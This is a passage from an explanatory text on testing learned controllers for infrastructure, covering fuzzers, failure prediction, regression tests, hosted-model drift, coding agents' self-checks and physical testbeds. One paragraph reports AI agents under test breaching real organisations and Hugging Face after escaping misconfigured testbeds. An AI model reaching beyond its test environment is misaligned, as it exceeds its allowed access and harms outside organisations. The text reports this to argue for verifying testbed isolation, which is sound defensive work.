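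Much of the difference on BipedalWalker comes from speed. QDFuzz chose its scenarios better, finding 5.6 crashes per 100 tests against 3.3 for MDPFuzz, but MDPFuzz ran nearly three times as many tests. G-Model, CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz found fewer crashes per test than random testing did, and they also spent time choosing scenarios. A random test takes about 18 seconds in CARLA, compared with a tenth of a second in BipedalWalker. The time spent choosing scenarios therefore hardly matters in CARLA, and both QDFuzz and G-Model overtook random testing there. A tester with a fast simulator should try random testing first, since it takes very little effort to set up and may find more crashes than a more elaborate method.

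The results also contradict earlier ones. On BipedalWalker, He and colleagues had found 658 crashes with CureFuzz and 126 with MDPFuzz, whereas Kang and colleagues found 1,000 and 11,945. One likely reason is that the two teams tested different versions of MDPFuzz. According to He and colleagues, its calculations took about 0.97 seconds on this task, compared with 0.011 for CureFuzz. A replication study later showed that simpler rules often worked better than MDPFuzz's original guidance, so Kang and colleagues used an updated version, which completed a whole test in 0.12 seconds. CureFuzz's settings may also have limited its count. It found exactly 1,000 crashes in every run, the same as the number of starting scenarios, which suggests that it stopped using each scenario after one crash. The ranking therefore depends on particular programs and settings as well as the ideas behind them, and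 a new release of any of these fuzzers could change it.

### Many crashes of the same kind

A count of crashes can be misleading. Downing and colleagues included a deliberately narrow strategy that took the image with the most violations so far and kept altering it slightly. It produced far more violations than any other strategy, but they were so similar that an engineer would learn little from examining more than a few.

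Kang and colleagues therefore grouped the crashes by similarity, once by starting scenario and once by how the run unfolded. MDPFuzz's 291 crashes in CARLA fell into an average of four groups by scenario but only two by behaviour. Random testing's 157 crashes fell into two groups by scenario and about six by behaviour. So MDPFuzz found more crashes, from more varied scenes, but they happened in fewer ways. SeqDivFuzz showed a similar pattern on BipedalWalker, with eight groups by scenario and two by behaviour. Many different starting conditions can evidently lead to the same mistake. A utility would learn more about what is wrong with its controller from a hundred overflows with six different causes than from three hundred that all come from a misreading gauge.

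These groups are only a rough guide to causes. Kang and colleagues inspected some of the robot's falls and found that one group contained forward falls at low speed and another contained backward falls. An engineer would probably treat these as two problems. But the number of groups depends on the clustering method, and two crashes that look alike can come from different faults.

The fuzzers also crashed the policies from almost entirely different starting cases. Kang and colleagues conclude that each fuzzer explores a different region and that testers should combine several. The advice is sensible, but the fuzzers may differ less than the lack of overlap suggests. A CARLA scenario has 63 numbers that the fuzzer can alter, so two searches could find the same weakness from different starting cases.

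Another of their experiments suggests that the crashes have more in common than their starting cases do. They used the last 25 steps before each fall to train a classifier to recognise BipedalWalker crashes found by one fuzzer, then tested it on crashes found by the others. It was right at least 93 per cent of the time for every pair of methods, and usually more than 95. However, this doesn't show that the fuzzers found the same faults. A robot about to fall may look much the same whatever went wrong earlier, just as a reservoir about to overflow is nearly full whatever the cause.

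### When only fifty runs are possible

A detailed hydraulic model of a town's pipes could take 15 minutes to simulate one day, which would allow 48 runs in 12 hours. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, compared methods under about this constraint, allowing each to check just 50 scenarios in the simulator. The tasks were parking a car among others, keeping a humanoid robot upright, and driving a small car along a track using camera images. They repeated each test ten times and counted only failures that were not already in the log of the policy's training. These are the average numbers of new failures in 50 runs:

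| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Track driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAMTEST, best search | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best rival predictor | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| MDPFuzz and random testing | under 1 | at most 4 | under 1 |

On the parking task, MDPFuzz and random testing each averaged 0.5. Removing MDPFuzz's coverage guidance made no real difference (0.7). These results seem to conflict with the 12-hour comparison, in which MDPFuzz did best.

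The test budget explains most of this result. On BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz found 3.3 crashes per 100 tests and random testing found 1.8. Over 50 tests, those rates give about 1.7 and 0.9 crashes, a difference that would be hard to see amid random variation. Over 12 hours, they give thousands of crashes. MDPFuzz's rate also includes gains from building on promising scenarios, and it has hardly any of these to use in 50 tests. The parking policy fails in about 1.4 per cent of scenarios, so 50 random tests should find 0.7 failures on average, and many sets of 50 will find none.

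DREAMTEST can do better because it starts with much more information. While a policy learns by trial and error, the training software can log every episode. For the parking task, the log held 5,099 episodes, 132 of them failures. DREAMTEST uses such a log to train a neural network called a world model. Given a new scenario, the world model predicts step by step what the policy will observe and do, and whether the episode will end in failure. It repeats the prediction several times for each scenario and averages the results. The search tries thousands of scenarios on the world model, and the simulator then runs only the 50 with the worst predicted results.

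The other predictors in the comparison skip the imagined episode and estimate the probability of failure directly from the scenario. Some worked well, but several found only zero to three new failures on the parking task. The imagined episodes drift from what really happens, but some drift is acceptable because the search depends only on ranking the scenarios correctly, and the simulator determines whether each one is really a failure.

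DREAMTEST therefore needs more than the 50 runs. If nobody had kept the training log, the tester would have to run thousands of episodes to replace it. A utility that trains its own controller in a simulator can keep the log with little extra effort, but one that buys a finished controller may not get it. The predictor also takes time to train. A single world model for the parking task takes about 20 minutes, and the best results came from using ten together. Training all ten in turn on one machine would take more than three hours for each version, which still fits into a weekly schedule.

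Prediction may not be worthwhile when the simulator is fast. DREAMTEST takes about 30 seconds to score 3,000 scenarios. In that time, the BipedalWalker simulator could run about 300 random tests and find five or six real crashes. Neither paper tests both kinds of method at both test budgets, so nobody has measured the point at which one becomes better than the other. But these figures suggest that the choice should depend largely on how long a run takes.

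The count of new failures also calls for some caution, because Xu and colleagues treat a failure as new unless all its numbers match a logged failure to four decimal places. A tiny variation on a known failure therefore counts as new. Several of the searches started from known failures, and one search in the track-driving task used 33 of its 50 runs on exact repeats of these failures. To check for near-duplicates, Xu and colleagues grouped the new failures by behaviour. DREAMTEST covered more groups than the other predictors in most comparisons, but in that track-driving search some less accurate predictors covered more, apparently because their errors kept them from searching repeatedly near the same failure.

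### Impossible and unsolvable scenarios

A fuzzer can easily produce failures that aren't evidence of a fault in the controller. Some come from impossible scenarios, such as a reservoir that begins the day at 7 metres, and others from possible scenarios that no controller could cope with. If the fuzzer is rewarded for any failure, it will tend to produce both kinds.

Simple rules can remove many of these cases. When He and colleagues tested the walking robot, they kept the first stretch of ground flat and put flat ground between any two hurdles, so that a good enough walker could always get through. In CARLA, they discarded scenes that began with a collision. A water utility could limit how fast demand may change and how many mains may burst at once. The Lamarr Institute warns that loose rules waste time on irrelevant cases, while overly strict ones may stop the search from ever covering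 enough of the possible inputs.

No such list of rules can cover every combination in a complex simulator, so Kang and colleagues added a more general check. They ran each failed scenario again with a second policy, trained independently and chosen for its reliability, and counted the failure only if this policy passed, which showed that the scenario was solvable. The check discards any scenario that both policies fail, even if a better policy might have passed, so it also removes genuine faults that the two policies share.

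How many failures this check discards depends on the second policy. That policy never failed in random testing on MountainCar and BipedalWalker, so the check probably discarded few failures there. In CARLA, it failed in 2.5 per cent of random scenarios, and the policy under test failed in 7.2 per cent. If the policy under test also failed in every scenario where the second policy did, the check would discard about a third of its failures. The share could be larger for a fuzzer that seeks out hard scenes.

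For the reservoir, the worst choice for the second policy would be last week's version. It was trained on nearly the same records as this week's, so the two probably share many weaknesses, and the check would discard failures caused by faults that persist from one retraining to the next. Ordinary switching rules, or an optimiser that someone else built, would be more independent. The utility could also use a program to work out afterwards whether any pump schedule would have kept the water within its limits. This would discard very few failures, but the program would have information about later events, such as a main bursting at six, and could fill the reservoir beforehand. The controller had no such warning, so it could not reasonably have been expected to avoid some of the remaining failures.

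Whichever check it uses, the utility should keep the discarded scenarios and have an engineer look at a sample. A scenario that no controller can handle may still be a reason to build a larger reservoir or buy a third pump.

### From found failures to a failure rate

The number of failures a fuzzer finds is a poor guide to how often the controller would fail in service, because a good fuzzer is designed to select scenarios likely to cause failures. In the 12-hour comparison, the same BipedalWalker policy crashed in 1.0 to 5.6 per cent of tests, depending on the method, and the same CARLA policy in 3.8 to 15.2 per cent. These percentages reflect the mix of scenarios each method selected, not the policies' true failure rates.

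To judge how serious a failure is, the utility has to estimate how often its causes occur together, because the fuzzer doesn't report this. Suppose the overflow in run 4 needs a quiet night, which happens one night in 20, a gauge error, one night in 1,000, and a pump delay, one night in 500. If these are independent, they coincide once in 10 million nights, or about 27,000 years, which is well within a limit of one overflow in 100 years. But if a failing communication line causes both the gauge error and the delay, the overflow could happen once in 20,000 nights, or about 55 years, which breaks the limit.

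Weighting the results by the operating profile is harder with a fuzzer than with a fixed test plan. The fuzzer selects each scenario based on all the previous results, so the tester needs to record how likely each selection was, and some scenarios may have had no chance of selection. It is usually simpler to run a separate set of days drawn at random from the operating profile and apply the rule for failure-free testing to them. The utility can then use fuzzing where it works best, to find specific faults for engineers to fix.

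Failures may remain even when a fuzzer finds none. On the two simpler tasks, CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz stopped finding crashes well before the 12 hours were up because they had run out of starting scenarios. MDPFuzz found almost 12 times as many crashes as CureFuzz in the same walking-robot policy, so a tester who used only CureFuzz might have wrongly concluded that it had found them all. A clean result is some evidence that no failures remain if the same fuzzer, with the same settings and budget, has found faults that engineers planted in the controller, but it is still weak evidence about faults of a different kind.

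The fuzzer finds failures in the simulator, which may not match failures in the real system. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on testing robots, notes that simulators have trouble reproducing real physics and sensor errors. A reservoir simulator in which pumps stop instantly would miss the overflow in run 4, however long the fuzzer ran. One that exaggerated the delay would produce overflows that could never happen, and the fuzzer would readily find them because it searches for whatever lowers the score. The utility can rule out some of these false alarms by rerunning the saved failures in a more detailed simulator, which is practical for a few dozen scenarios even at 15 minutes each.

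## Simulator experiments: testing again after the system has changed

The scenarios a fuzzer saves are also useful for testing later versions, because rerunning them takes far less time than a new search. But each saved pass or fail verdict is a result for the version the fuzzer tested. When the utility installs a new version, it has to decide how far it can rely on the old verdicts and which scenarios to rerun.

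### How quickly verdicts go out of date

Xu and colleagues measured this while preparing data for DREAMTEST, the failure predictor described in the previous section. Their training logs held a verdict for every episode, but the policy went on learning after most of those episodes. Earlier work had treated the logged verdicts as true of the finished policy. Xu and colleagues instead ran most of the logged scenarios again with the finished policy:

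| Task | Scenarios rerun | Verdicts changed | Fail to pass | Pass to fail | Failure rate, logged | Failure rate, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 91 (2.0%) | 71 | 20 | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 845 (7.9%) | 439 | 406 | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| Track driving | 5,162 | 518 (10.0%) | 227 | 291 | 11.5% | 12.8% |

The share of changed verdicts looks small because most scenarios pass both times. Verdicts changed much more often among the logged failures. The finished policy passed 71 of the roughly 118 logged failures in parking (60 per cent), 59 per cent of those in the humanoid task and 38 per cent of those in track driving. It also failed some scenarios that had passed before, all of which a tester who reran only the old failures would have missed. These made up roughly 30 per cent of its failures in parking, 57 per cent in the humanoid task and 44 per cent in track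 driving.

Some verdicts may have changed by chance, since a simulator with random elements can give different results for the same policy. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that verdicts from single runs are noisy, but they don't estimate how many of the changes come from randomness and how many from learning. If chance were the only cause, a changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way. In parking, 71 of 91 changes went from fail to pass, which would happen by chance less than once in a million times, so the policy had almost certainly improved. In the humanoid task, the near balance between 439 and 406 could easily be due to chance, but the policy could also have become better at some situations and worse at others. In track driving, an imbalance as large as the one found would happen by chance only about once in 200 times, so the finished policy was probably a little worse than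 the logged results indicated.

A tester can measure the randomness by running one version twice on the same scenarios. If 3 per cent of verdicts change between two runs of this week's reservoir controller, and 8 per cent change between last week's version and this week's, chance explains about 3 of the 8 percentage points. The tester can also fix the random numbers. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) store each starting state with a key that determines all the randomness in the simulator, so a policy that always picks its most likely action behaves identically every time. However, a fixed key tests only one of the many sequences of events that could follow from the same starting state.

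Randomness matters especially for saved failures. Suppose the controller overflows the reservoir in half the runs of some scenario, and the fuzzer saves that scenario after one bad run. The scenario then has a 50 per cent chance of passing its next run, even if nobody has changed the controller. The utility should therefore run it several times before calling the fault fixed. If the fault were still there, five passes in a row would happen only about 3 per cent of the time.

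Outdated verdicts can still help a tester choose which scenarios to run. DREAMTEST learned from the logged verdicts, so Xu and colleagues checked its predictions against both old and new ones. It rated a failing parking scenario as riskier than a passing one 83 per cent of the time by the old verdicts and 82 per cent by the new. The old and new figures also hardly differed in the other two tasks. The utility can reasonably use last month's results to choose this week's scenarios, as long as it then runs them.

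### Retraining on the failures that testing found

Engineers will want to train the next version on the failures that a fuzzer found. Kang and colleagues tried this with the walking robot, because they considered the car in the valley too simple and city driving would have taken more than a month of training. For each of their six test methods (five fuzzers and random testing), they split the crashes found in 12 hours into single steps. They mixed 10,000 of these steps with 90,000 from the policy's original training data, gave the crash steps ten times the weight, and trained the policy further. Then they ran the same method for another 12 hours from the same starting scenarios.

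By this measure, QDFuzz's crashes were the most useful. QDFuzz found 2,418 crashes before the retraining and 1,414 after it, a drop of 41.5 per cent. (These counts come from a separate set of runs and are not comparable with those in the previous section.) But Kang and colleagues also tested every retrained policy with the other five methods. Each row below is one retrained policy, and the columns give the change in the number of crashes each method found:

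| Trained on crashes from | Random | MDPFuzz | QDFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz | SeqDivFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −8.1% | −24.5% | −51.2% | −7.9% | −0.2% | +15.3% |
| MDPFuzz | −10.7% | −19.5% | −59.3% | −9.1% | −0.7% | +23.5% |
| QDFuzz | +15.1% | +30.7% | −41.5% | −19.5% | −1.5% | +22.4% |
| G-Model | +27.6% | +15.3% | +2.9% | −14.1% | −2.4% | +17.6% |
| CureFuzz | +47.8% | +26.1% | −57.7% | −13.1% | 0.0% | +17.6% |
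| SeqDivFuzz | −17.5% | −6.7% | −79.5% | −11.9% | −2.0% | −11.8% |

The policy trained on QDFuzz's crashes crashed 15.1 per cent more often under random testing and 30.7 per cent more often under MDPFuzz. Across the whole table, crashes fell by an average of 16 per cent when the retest used the method that supplied the training cases, and by 4 per cent when it used another method. No policy crashed more often when retested with the same method, but crashes rose in 12 of the 30 combinations that used a different one.

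Retesting with the same method makes the policy look better than it is. The search starts from the same scenarios and follows the same rules, so it covers much the same region, where the policy has just had extra training. The policy can do well there and still have become worse elsewhere, because further training changes the whole network, not only its response to the cases it trained on.

That only partly explains QDFuzz's 41.5 per cent drop, because four of the other five retrained policies had even larger drops under QDFuzz. One of them, trained on CureFuzz's crashes, did 47.8 per cent worse under random testing. QDFuzz's count therefore tends to fall after almost any retraining of this robot, and a fall is weak evidence that the policy is more robust overall. The policy trained on SeqDivFuzz's crashes was the only one to improve under all six methods, although SeqDivFuzz had found the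 fewest crashes. Kang and colleagues credit SeqDivFuzz's variety, and they may be right, but the table covers one simulated robot and gives a single figure for each combination of policy and method, with no measure of spread.

Held-back cases avoid the practised-exam problem, because nobody uses them for training. Kang and colleagues had set aside 1,000 random scenarios, of which the original policy failed 16. They report each retrained policy's failure rate on this set and its regression faults, or new failures. The number of old failures that retraining fixed follows from these figures:

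| Trained on crashes from | Failures in 1,000 | Regression faults | Old failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26 | 20 | 10 |
| MDPFuzz | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| QDFuzz | 19 | 15 | 12 |
| G-Model | 13 | 11 | 14 |
| CureFuzz | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 16 | 14 | 14 |

Regression faults made up 0.9 to 2.0 per cent of the scenarios, against an original failure rate of 1.6 per cent. Retraining replaced most of the old failures with new ones. The policy trained on SeqDivFuzz's crashes failed exactly as often as the original, but 14 of its 16 failures were new. A utility that compared only the failure rates would see no change, even though its operators' knowledge of when to watch the controller would be almost entirely out of date.

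The first row gives another reason for caution about retests. Random testing found 8.1 per cent fewer crashes after the policy had trained on its crashes, yet failures on the held-back scenarios rose from 16 to 26. With numbers this small, a change of that size could happen by chance about one time in ten.

The statistical argument for carrying evidence forward depends on the probability that a retrained version is no worse than its predecessor. Three of the six retrained policies did at least as well as the original on the held-back scenarios. This is consistent with the even odds suggested by symmetry, but six attempts on one robot are very weak evidence. After a year, the utility could make its own, better estimate by comparing each of its 52 versions with the previous one on several thousand held-back days.

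The held-back set has to be large enough to reveal regression faults. By the rule for failure-free testing, if retraining breaks 1 per cent of scenarios, a set of about 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The utility also has to keep the held-back scenarios, even the interesting ones, out of the training data afterwards. Once the controller has trained on them, they no longer test how it handles days it hasn't practised.

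### Comparing two versions on the same day

Differential testing runs two versions of a system on identical inputs and flags where their outputs differ. A retrained controller usually produces far too many differences, such as the 900 pump decisions that differed between schedules A and B, so the tester needs to pick out the ones that matter.

Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, do this with metamorphic relations, like the one between harder and easier days. Their program, CoCoMagic, measures how badly each version breaks a relation and searches for scenarios in which the two versions differ most. Suppose the reservoir's relation is that the safety margin should not shrink when pump 2 returns to service earlier in the day. The margin is the robustness score for the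 level range, in metres:

| Version | Pump 2 out until 18:00 | Pump 2 out until 10:00 | Breaks the relation by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week's | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| This week's | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Both versions keep the water within its limits on both days, and this week's does better on the harder day, so an ordinary pass/fail test would find nothing wrong. The relation shows that when a pump returns early, this week's version performs much worse than it could. Last week's version did not have this weakness, so the retraining probably introduced it.

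The experiment used InterFuser, a program that drives a car in the CARLA simulator using cameras and laser sensors. It compared the original release with a version that Yousefizadeh and colleagues had retrained on newly collected data, much as the utility retrains its controller. Of the 11 relations they used, five required the car to slow down when, for example, a pedestrian appeared or night fell. The other six required its steering to stay the same when some detail changed, such as the speed of an obstacle. CoCoMagic evolves scenarios and changes to them in separate pools, and scores members of each pool in combination with members of the other. It penalises scenarios that differ greatly from about 800 recorded driving scenes, so that the differences it finds between the two versions are likely to matter in use.

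Each search was limited to 500 evaluations of about two minutes each. CoCoMagic ran any promising case twice more and took the median of the three results to limit the effect of simulator randomness. Within that limit, it found more distinct, serious differences between the versions than random search or a standard genetic algorithm did. A further step fits simple rules to the findings, which give an engineer somewhere to start. For the reservoir, a rule might be that the versions differ more when night demand is below 60 cubic metres an hour and pump 2 is off.

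The result depends on the relations used. The driving rules bring back the problem of expected answers, since a car that was already driving slowly enough for night breaks a rule without doing anything dangerous. A difference may also be an improvement, so someone has to check which version broke the relation. Above all, comparing versions cannot reveal a fault that both share. If neither last week's controller nor this week's can cope with a worn pump, both will fail in the same way and the search will not detect the fault. The utility therefore still has to test each version against its fixed limits on the water level.

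### Test cases that suit many versions

A fuzzer tailors its scenarios to the policy it is testing, so they may be poor tests of the next one. Betten and colleagues measured how well such scenarios carry over. They trained more than 100 policies for each of four small arcade games and used MDPFuzz to collect failures of the best one. They kept the failures that at least one other strong policy could avoid and tested them on 20 policies not used in the selection. On average, these policies failed 88 per cent of the cases in *Space Invaders* but only 24 per cent in *Breakout*. Failures collected from one version of a system may therefore be an excellent test of the next version or nearly useless, depending on the task.

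Their remedy is to select cases using several policies. Fifteen policies run each candidate case. If all of them fail, the method discards the case as possibly unsolvable. Otherwise, the case's difficulty is the share of policies that fail it, so the hardest case the method can keep is one that 14 of the 15 fail. To preserve variety, the method groups cases into cells by how the policies behaved and how confident they were, and keeps only the hardest case in each cell.

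Using 15 policies instead of one to select cases from MDPFuzz's failures raised the failure rate of the 20 new policies by 5 to 17 percentage points. Keeping the hardest case in each cell also made the suite more varied. In *Space Invaders*, this suite led to 31 different observations per case, compared with about 2 when the suite was just the 2,500 hardest cases overall. Adding more policies made the cases harder, but by less each time, while the computation required rose in proportion to the number of policies.

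A utility that retrains weekly can keep its old versions and use the last 15 to select test cases for each new one. Running a candidate case on all 15 takes 15 seconds if a simulated day takes a second, but nearly four hours in the detailed hydraulic model, where a day takes 15 minutes. Betten and colleagues trained their policies separately, whereas the utility's versions learned from overlapping records and may all fail for the same reason. The method would then discard the cases that reveal their common fault. Adding a few controllers of another kind, such as ordinary switching rules, would help.

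The experiment also tested reuse on policies that were trained in the same way for the same unchanged game and split into two groups that were about equally good, so it doesn't show how long a suite stays useful as the policies and their surroundings change. Cases chosen before the dairy opened don't include a night with the dairy's demand, so the utility has to add new cases regularly.

### Hosted models that change without notice

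An operator that uses a hosted language model usually can't compare versions side by side, because the supplier may already have withdrawn the old one. The operator may not even know that there is a new one. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew attention to this problem in 2023 by putting the same questions to the March and June releases of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The March release correctly judged whether numbers were prime 84 per cent of the time, and the June release 51 per cent. The size of the drop depended heavily on the choice of questions. Their first draft tested only prime numbers, and accuracy appeared to fall from 98 to 2 per cent because the June release called nearly every number composite.

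An operator that regularly sends a system the same questions can use statistical tests to account for randomness in the answers. Suppose the utility uses a hosted model to sort alarm messages by urgency, and the model normally gets 90 per cent right. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 85 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the utility needs about 680 answers from before the change and 680 from after it. If it repeats the comparison every day, it also needs a method that accounts for repeated testing, such as the betting account described earlier.

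Detecting that a model has changed is easier than detecting that it has become worse. The best questions for detecting change are ones the model answers inconsistently. If it gives a certain answer with probability *p*, and an update slightly shifts the odds of that answer, the number of repeats needed to detect the shift is proportional to 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)). A question that the model answers the same way 99 per cent of the time needs about 25 times as many repeats as one on which its answers are evenly split. The utility could therefore keep two sets of questions, a borderline set that needs fewer repeats and can be asked every day, and a realistic set to run in full whenever the daily answers shift. Neither set would reveal a change confined to a subject that its questions don't cover.

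The utility should also record which version made each decision, or it will not be able to trace a bad outcome later. In *OOM-RL II*, Liu and Chen (2026) had a year of results from their own live trading system, but they could not fully establish from their records which software version had produced which recommendation.

### Noticing that a new test is needed

Drift can make test results out of date even without a new version, so someone has to notice it before retesting. Some designers rely on the system itself to notice drift, but Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) found this unreliable in *Blind to What They Can Fix*. They studied agents that write a program to do a task, run it, study its failures and revise it over many rounds. The finished program then runs without the agent, alongside checks the agent wrote that are meant to detect problems.

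The researchers changed the environment in ways the agents had not seen, for example by delaying an observation or altering what an action did. They counted a failure when the program kept less than half of its original score over ten runs. For each failure they recorded whether the program's own checks raised an alarm, and whether a one-line rule would have done so when the number of successes fell below half its usual level. These are the results for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent:

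| Task | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the one-line rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seaquest* (arcade game) | 168 | 52% | 7% |
| *Kangaroo* (arcade game) | 22 | 55% | 9% |
| Adding and removing servers as demand changes | 25 | 64% | 8% |
| Compiling reports from office applications | 28 | 89% | not possible |
| *Craftax* (survival game) | 8 | 0% | 25% |

The server task most resembles the reservoir, since both involve matching supply to a varying demand within limits. But the server results come from only four programs, and the 95 per cent interval for the 64 per cent figure runs from 29 to 92 per cent. Five of the changes caused nearly two-thirds of the *Seaquest* failures. The exact percentages could therefore easily differ elsewhere, but the advantage of the one-line rule is large in three of the four tasks where it was possible.

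One failure shows why the checks missed so much. In *Seaquest*, a submarine rescues divers, and one program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. After the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one again. The check had nothing to examine and raised no alarm, even though rescues fell to zero. The same could happen with a pump controller. If a check tests that the water level rises after each pump start, and a fault keeps any pump from starting, the check will raise no alarm as the reservoir empties. A criterion for the water level itself catches this at once.

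The agents could usually fix failures that their checks had missed. When the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 undetected failures in *Seaquest* and all 37 in the server task. It worked on different runs from those used for scoring, so these figures are not inflated in the way the retest described above was. In simulated ten-day deployments of the failing server programs, the programs achieved 37 per cent of their normal value without any repair and 56 per cent when their own checks called the agent. Perfect repairs would have added only 3 points to the second figure. A monitor built from records of normal runs increased the value to 83 per cent, but it also raised alarms under more than half of the changes that did no serious harm.

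When the researchers told Codex that only a failed check would call it back, all 16 new *Seaquest* programs included a check that rescues were still happening, and the share of missed failures fell from 69 to 6 per cent. Three openly available models given the same instruction still missed 84 to 100 per cent of failures in the office task. An operator that relies on an agent's own checks should therefore test them by causing failures on purpose, and repeat the test when the model behind the agent changes.

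Outcome rules need an outcome that the program can observe. In the office task, the program could not determine whether its report was correct, so the better-instructed Codex compared the answers to independent queries and missed no failures. Similarly, nobody can tell on the day whether a plan from the utility's maintenance-planning agent is right. The agent could at least compare the running hours in its notes with the pumps' meters and ask for help when they disagree.

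## Trials on models and testbeds of real infrastructure

In the experiments so far, software simulated everything around the controller, including its sensors and the machines it controls. In a real pumping station, a command travels over a network to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that switches the pump motor, and the level reading comes back the same way. Messages can arrive late, motors take time to stop, and gauges stick. A simulator includes these effects only if somebody thought to program them, so engineers replace the simulated parts with real ones in stages.

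### From simulation to a live trial

| Level of test | What is real | What it can reveal for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | The learned controller | Bad decisions |
| Virtual controllers | Also the PLC programs and the messages they exchange | Wrong units, lost or misordered messages |
| Hardware in the loop | Also the control equipment, connected to a simulated process | Delays, restarts, electrical faults |
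| Small physical testbed | Also water, pumps and gauges, at reduced scale | Noisy or sticking sensors, leaks |
| Supervised live trial | Everything, with staff ready to take over | Wear, real demand, how staff respond |

A virtual controller is software that imitates a programmable logic controller (PLC) closely enough to run the same program. Testing the learned controller with one would show, for example, whether it reads a level in metres when the PLC sends centimetres. Laboratories often combine live, emulated and simulated equipment. Sandia National Laboratories (2016), a US government research centre, describes a platform called SCEPTRE that does this and costs less than lab-scale or real tests. Slides from CESER, the US Energy Department's office for energy security and cybersecurity, propose trying new control technology in a physics simulation coupled to emulated devices, then on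 a testbed, before industrial use.

Including hardware in the loop mainly adds realistic timing to a test. The reservoir's monitor closes the inlet valve at 4.83 metres, a threshold that was set on the assumption that a new reading arrives every minute. If the link stalls for ten minutes and the PLC keeps repeating its last reading, the water can rise 0.20 metres unnoticed instead of 0.02, and peak at 5.18 metres. A check for missing readings would not catch this, because readings keep arriving. A tester with the real PLC and network can slow the link and observe the effect.

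*As data-center demand grows*, an article in Sandia Lab News, describes a voltage controller that passed through several of these levels. It coordinates inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. After simulations, the engineers connected the controller to commercial inverters and a real-time grid simulator, and checked whether it still worked when messages arrived late. One of the engineers, Rachid Darbali-Zamora, explained that simulations don't really capture communication problems. They then tried the controller at two sites in Texas, one of which includes a data centre.

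The field trial compared voltage graphs from one full day with the controller on and another with it off. The voltage, usually about 5 per cent above its target, was closer to it with the controller on. This is weak evidence, because weather and demand can differ between two days, and the article gives no figures for the improvement. The cooling trial described earlier had a much better design, alternating two controllers for three months.

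Real equipment also runs in real time. A fast simulator can simulate a day of reservoir operation in a second, but a real valve that takes five minutes to move needs ten minutes to close and reopen. The utility can therefore fuzz in the simulator and rerun only the saved failures on the hardware. Rerunning thirty failures, each with the two hours leading up to it, takes two and a half days, which fits into a weekly release schedule.

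### Fuzzing equipment that moves water

Running a fuzzer on a working plant would cause the failures it is meant to find. Some commands do damage even while the reservoir stays within its limits. When a fast valve suddenly stops water moving at speed *v*, the pressure in the pipe rises by about *ρcv*, where *ρ* is the density of water and *c* is the speed at which a pressure wave travels along the pipe. For water moving at 1 metre a second in a metal pipe, this is roughly 1,000 × 1,000 × 1 pascals, or 10 bar, well above the usual pressure in a town's mains. Repeated starts can overheat a pump motor, and a malformed message can crash a PLC and leave the pump running. If a test floods a road, the tester also has no way to undo the flooding for the next run.

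*Learning-Guided Network Fuzzing for Testing Cyber-Physical System Defences* (2019) describes a fuzzer tested on Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) and a small distribution network, WADI. SWaT is a scaled-down but fully working treatment plant in Singapore that produces up to five gallons (19 litres) of drinking water a minute. A model trained on plant records predicted how each combination of pump and valve commands would affect the sensors, and a search program chose commands likely to push readings out of their safe ranges. The fuzzer drove the two testbeds into 27 different unsafe states of flow, pressure and tank level, including six that an established set of attacks did not cover. Two attacks on SWaT also got past a defence that checked whether readings were physically consistent.

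That method needed many records and information about which commands it was changing. *Active Fuzzing for Testing and Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) tested a fuzzer that had no information about how the network messages were encoded. The fuzzer flipped individual bits, learned which ones affected the plant, and selected further messages expected to improve its predictions most. It found ways to disturb flow and pressure and to overfill or drain tanks, using much less data and time than the closest comparable method.

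Both experiments used machine learning in the fuzzer, but the controllers they tested followed conventional rules. They are good evidence that fuzzing works through real networks, pumps and gauges, but they don't show how a learned controller would perform. SWaT is also much smaller than a town's plant. One of the reservoir's pumps delivers about 175 times as much water as SWaT produces. A fault in message handling could easily carry over to equipment of any size, but it's hard to predict how long a large valve takes to close from tests on a small one.

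A testbed protects the public only if nothing in it can reach the working plant. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations from misconfigured tests. That same month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Testers therefore need to check a testbed's isolation separately. For the reservoir, an engineer could try to reach the live PLCs, the office network and the internet from every machine in the testbed, using every password stored there. The engineer should repeat this check after any change to the network and before the agent under test gets its tools.

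### Power grids under attack

The longest series of open trials on infrastructure control is Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a set of competitions on simulated electricity grids. An agent can switch lines on or off, change how they connect at substations and, in some editions, adjust generators. One of the 2020 grids had 36 substations and 59 lines, which allow about 1.88 × 10²¹ layouts. The organisers could not list the right ones, so they judged agents by outcomes, chiefly how long the grid stayed up and how much it cost to run.

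*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) describes two tracks in the 2020 competition. In the first, a simulated opponent disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. In the second, agents trained on five energy mixes with between 10 and 30 per cent renewables, then faced unknown mixes within the same range. The second track therefore did not test agents on conditions more extreme than those in training, but a town's next heatwave may be hotter than any in its records.

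Agents that did well against the competition's opponent did not necessarily cope with others. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) tested several leading agents from 2020, including two winners, against an attacker that had learned where to strike, and found them vulnerable. *PowRL* (2022) reports that its agent, which came out after the competition, was the only one to survive a scenario with one of the strongest attacks. Because this is a single scenario picked out afterwards, it is weak evidence of how the agent would handle other attacks.

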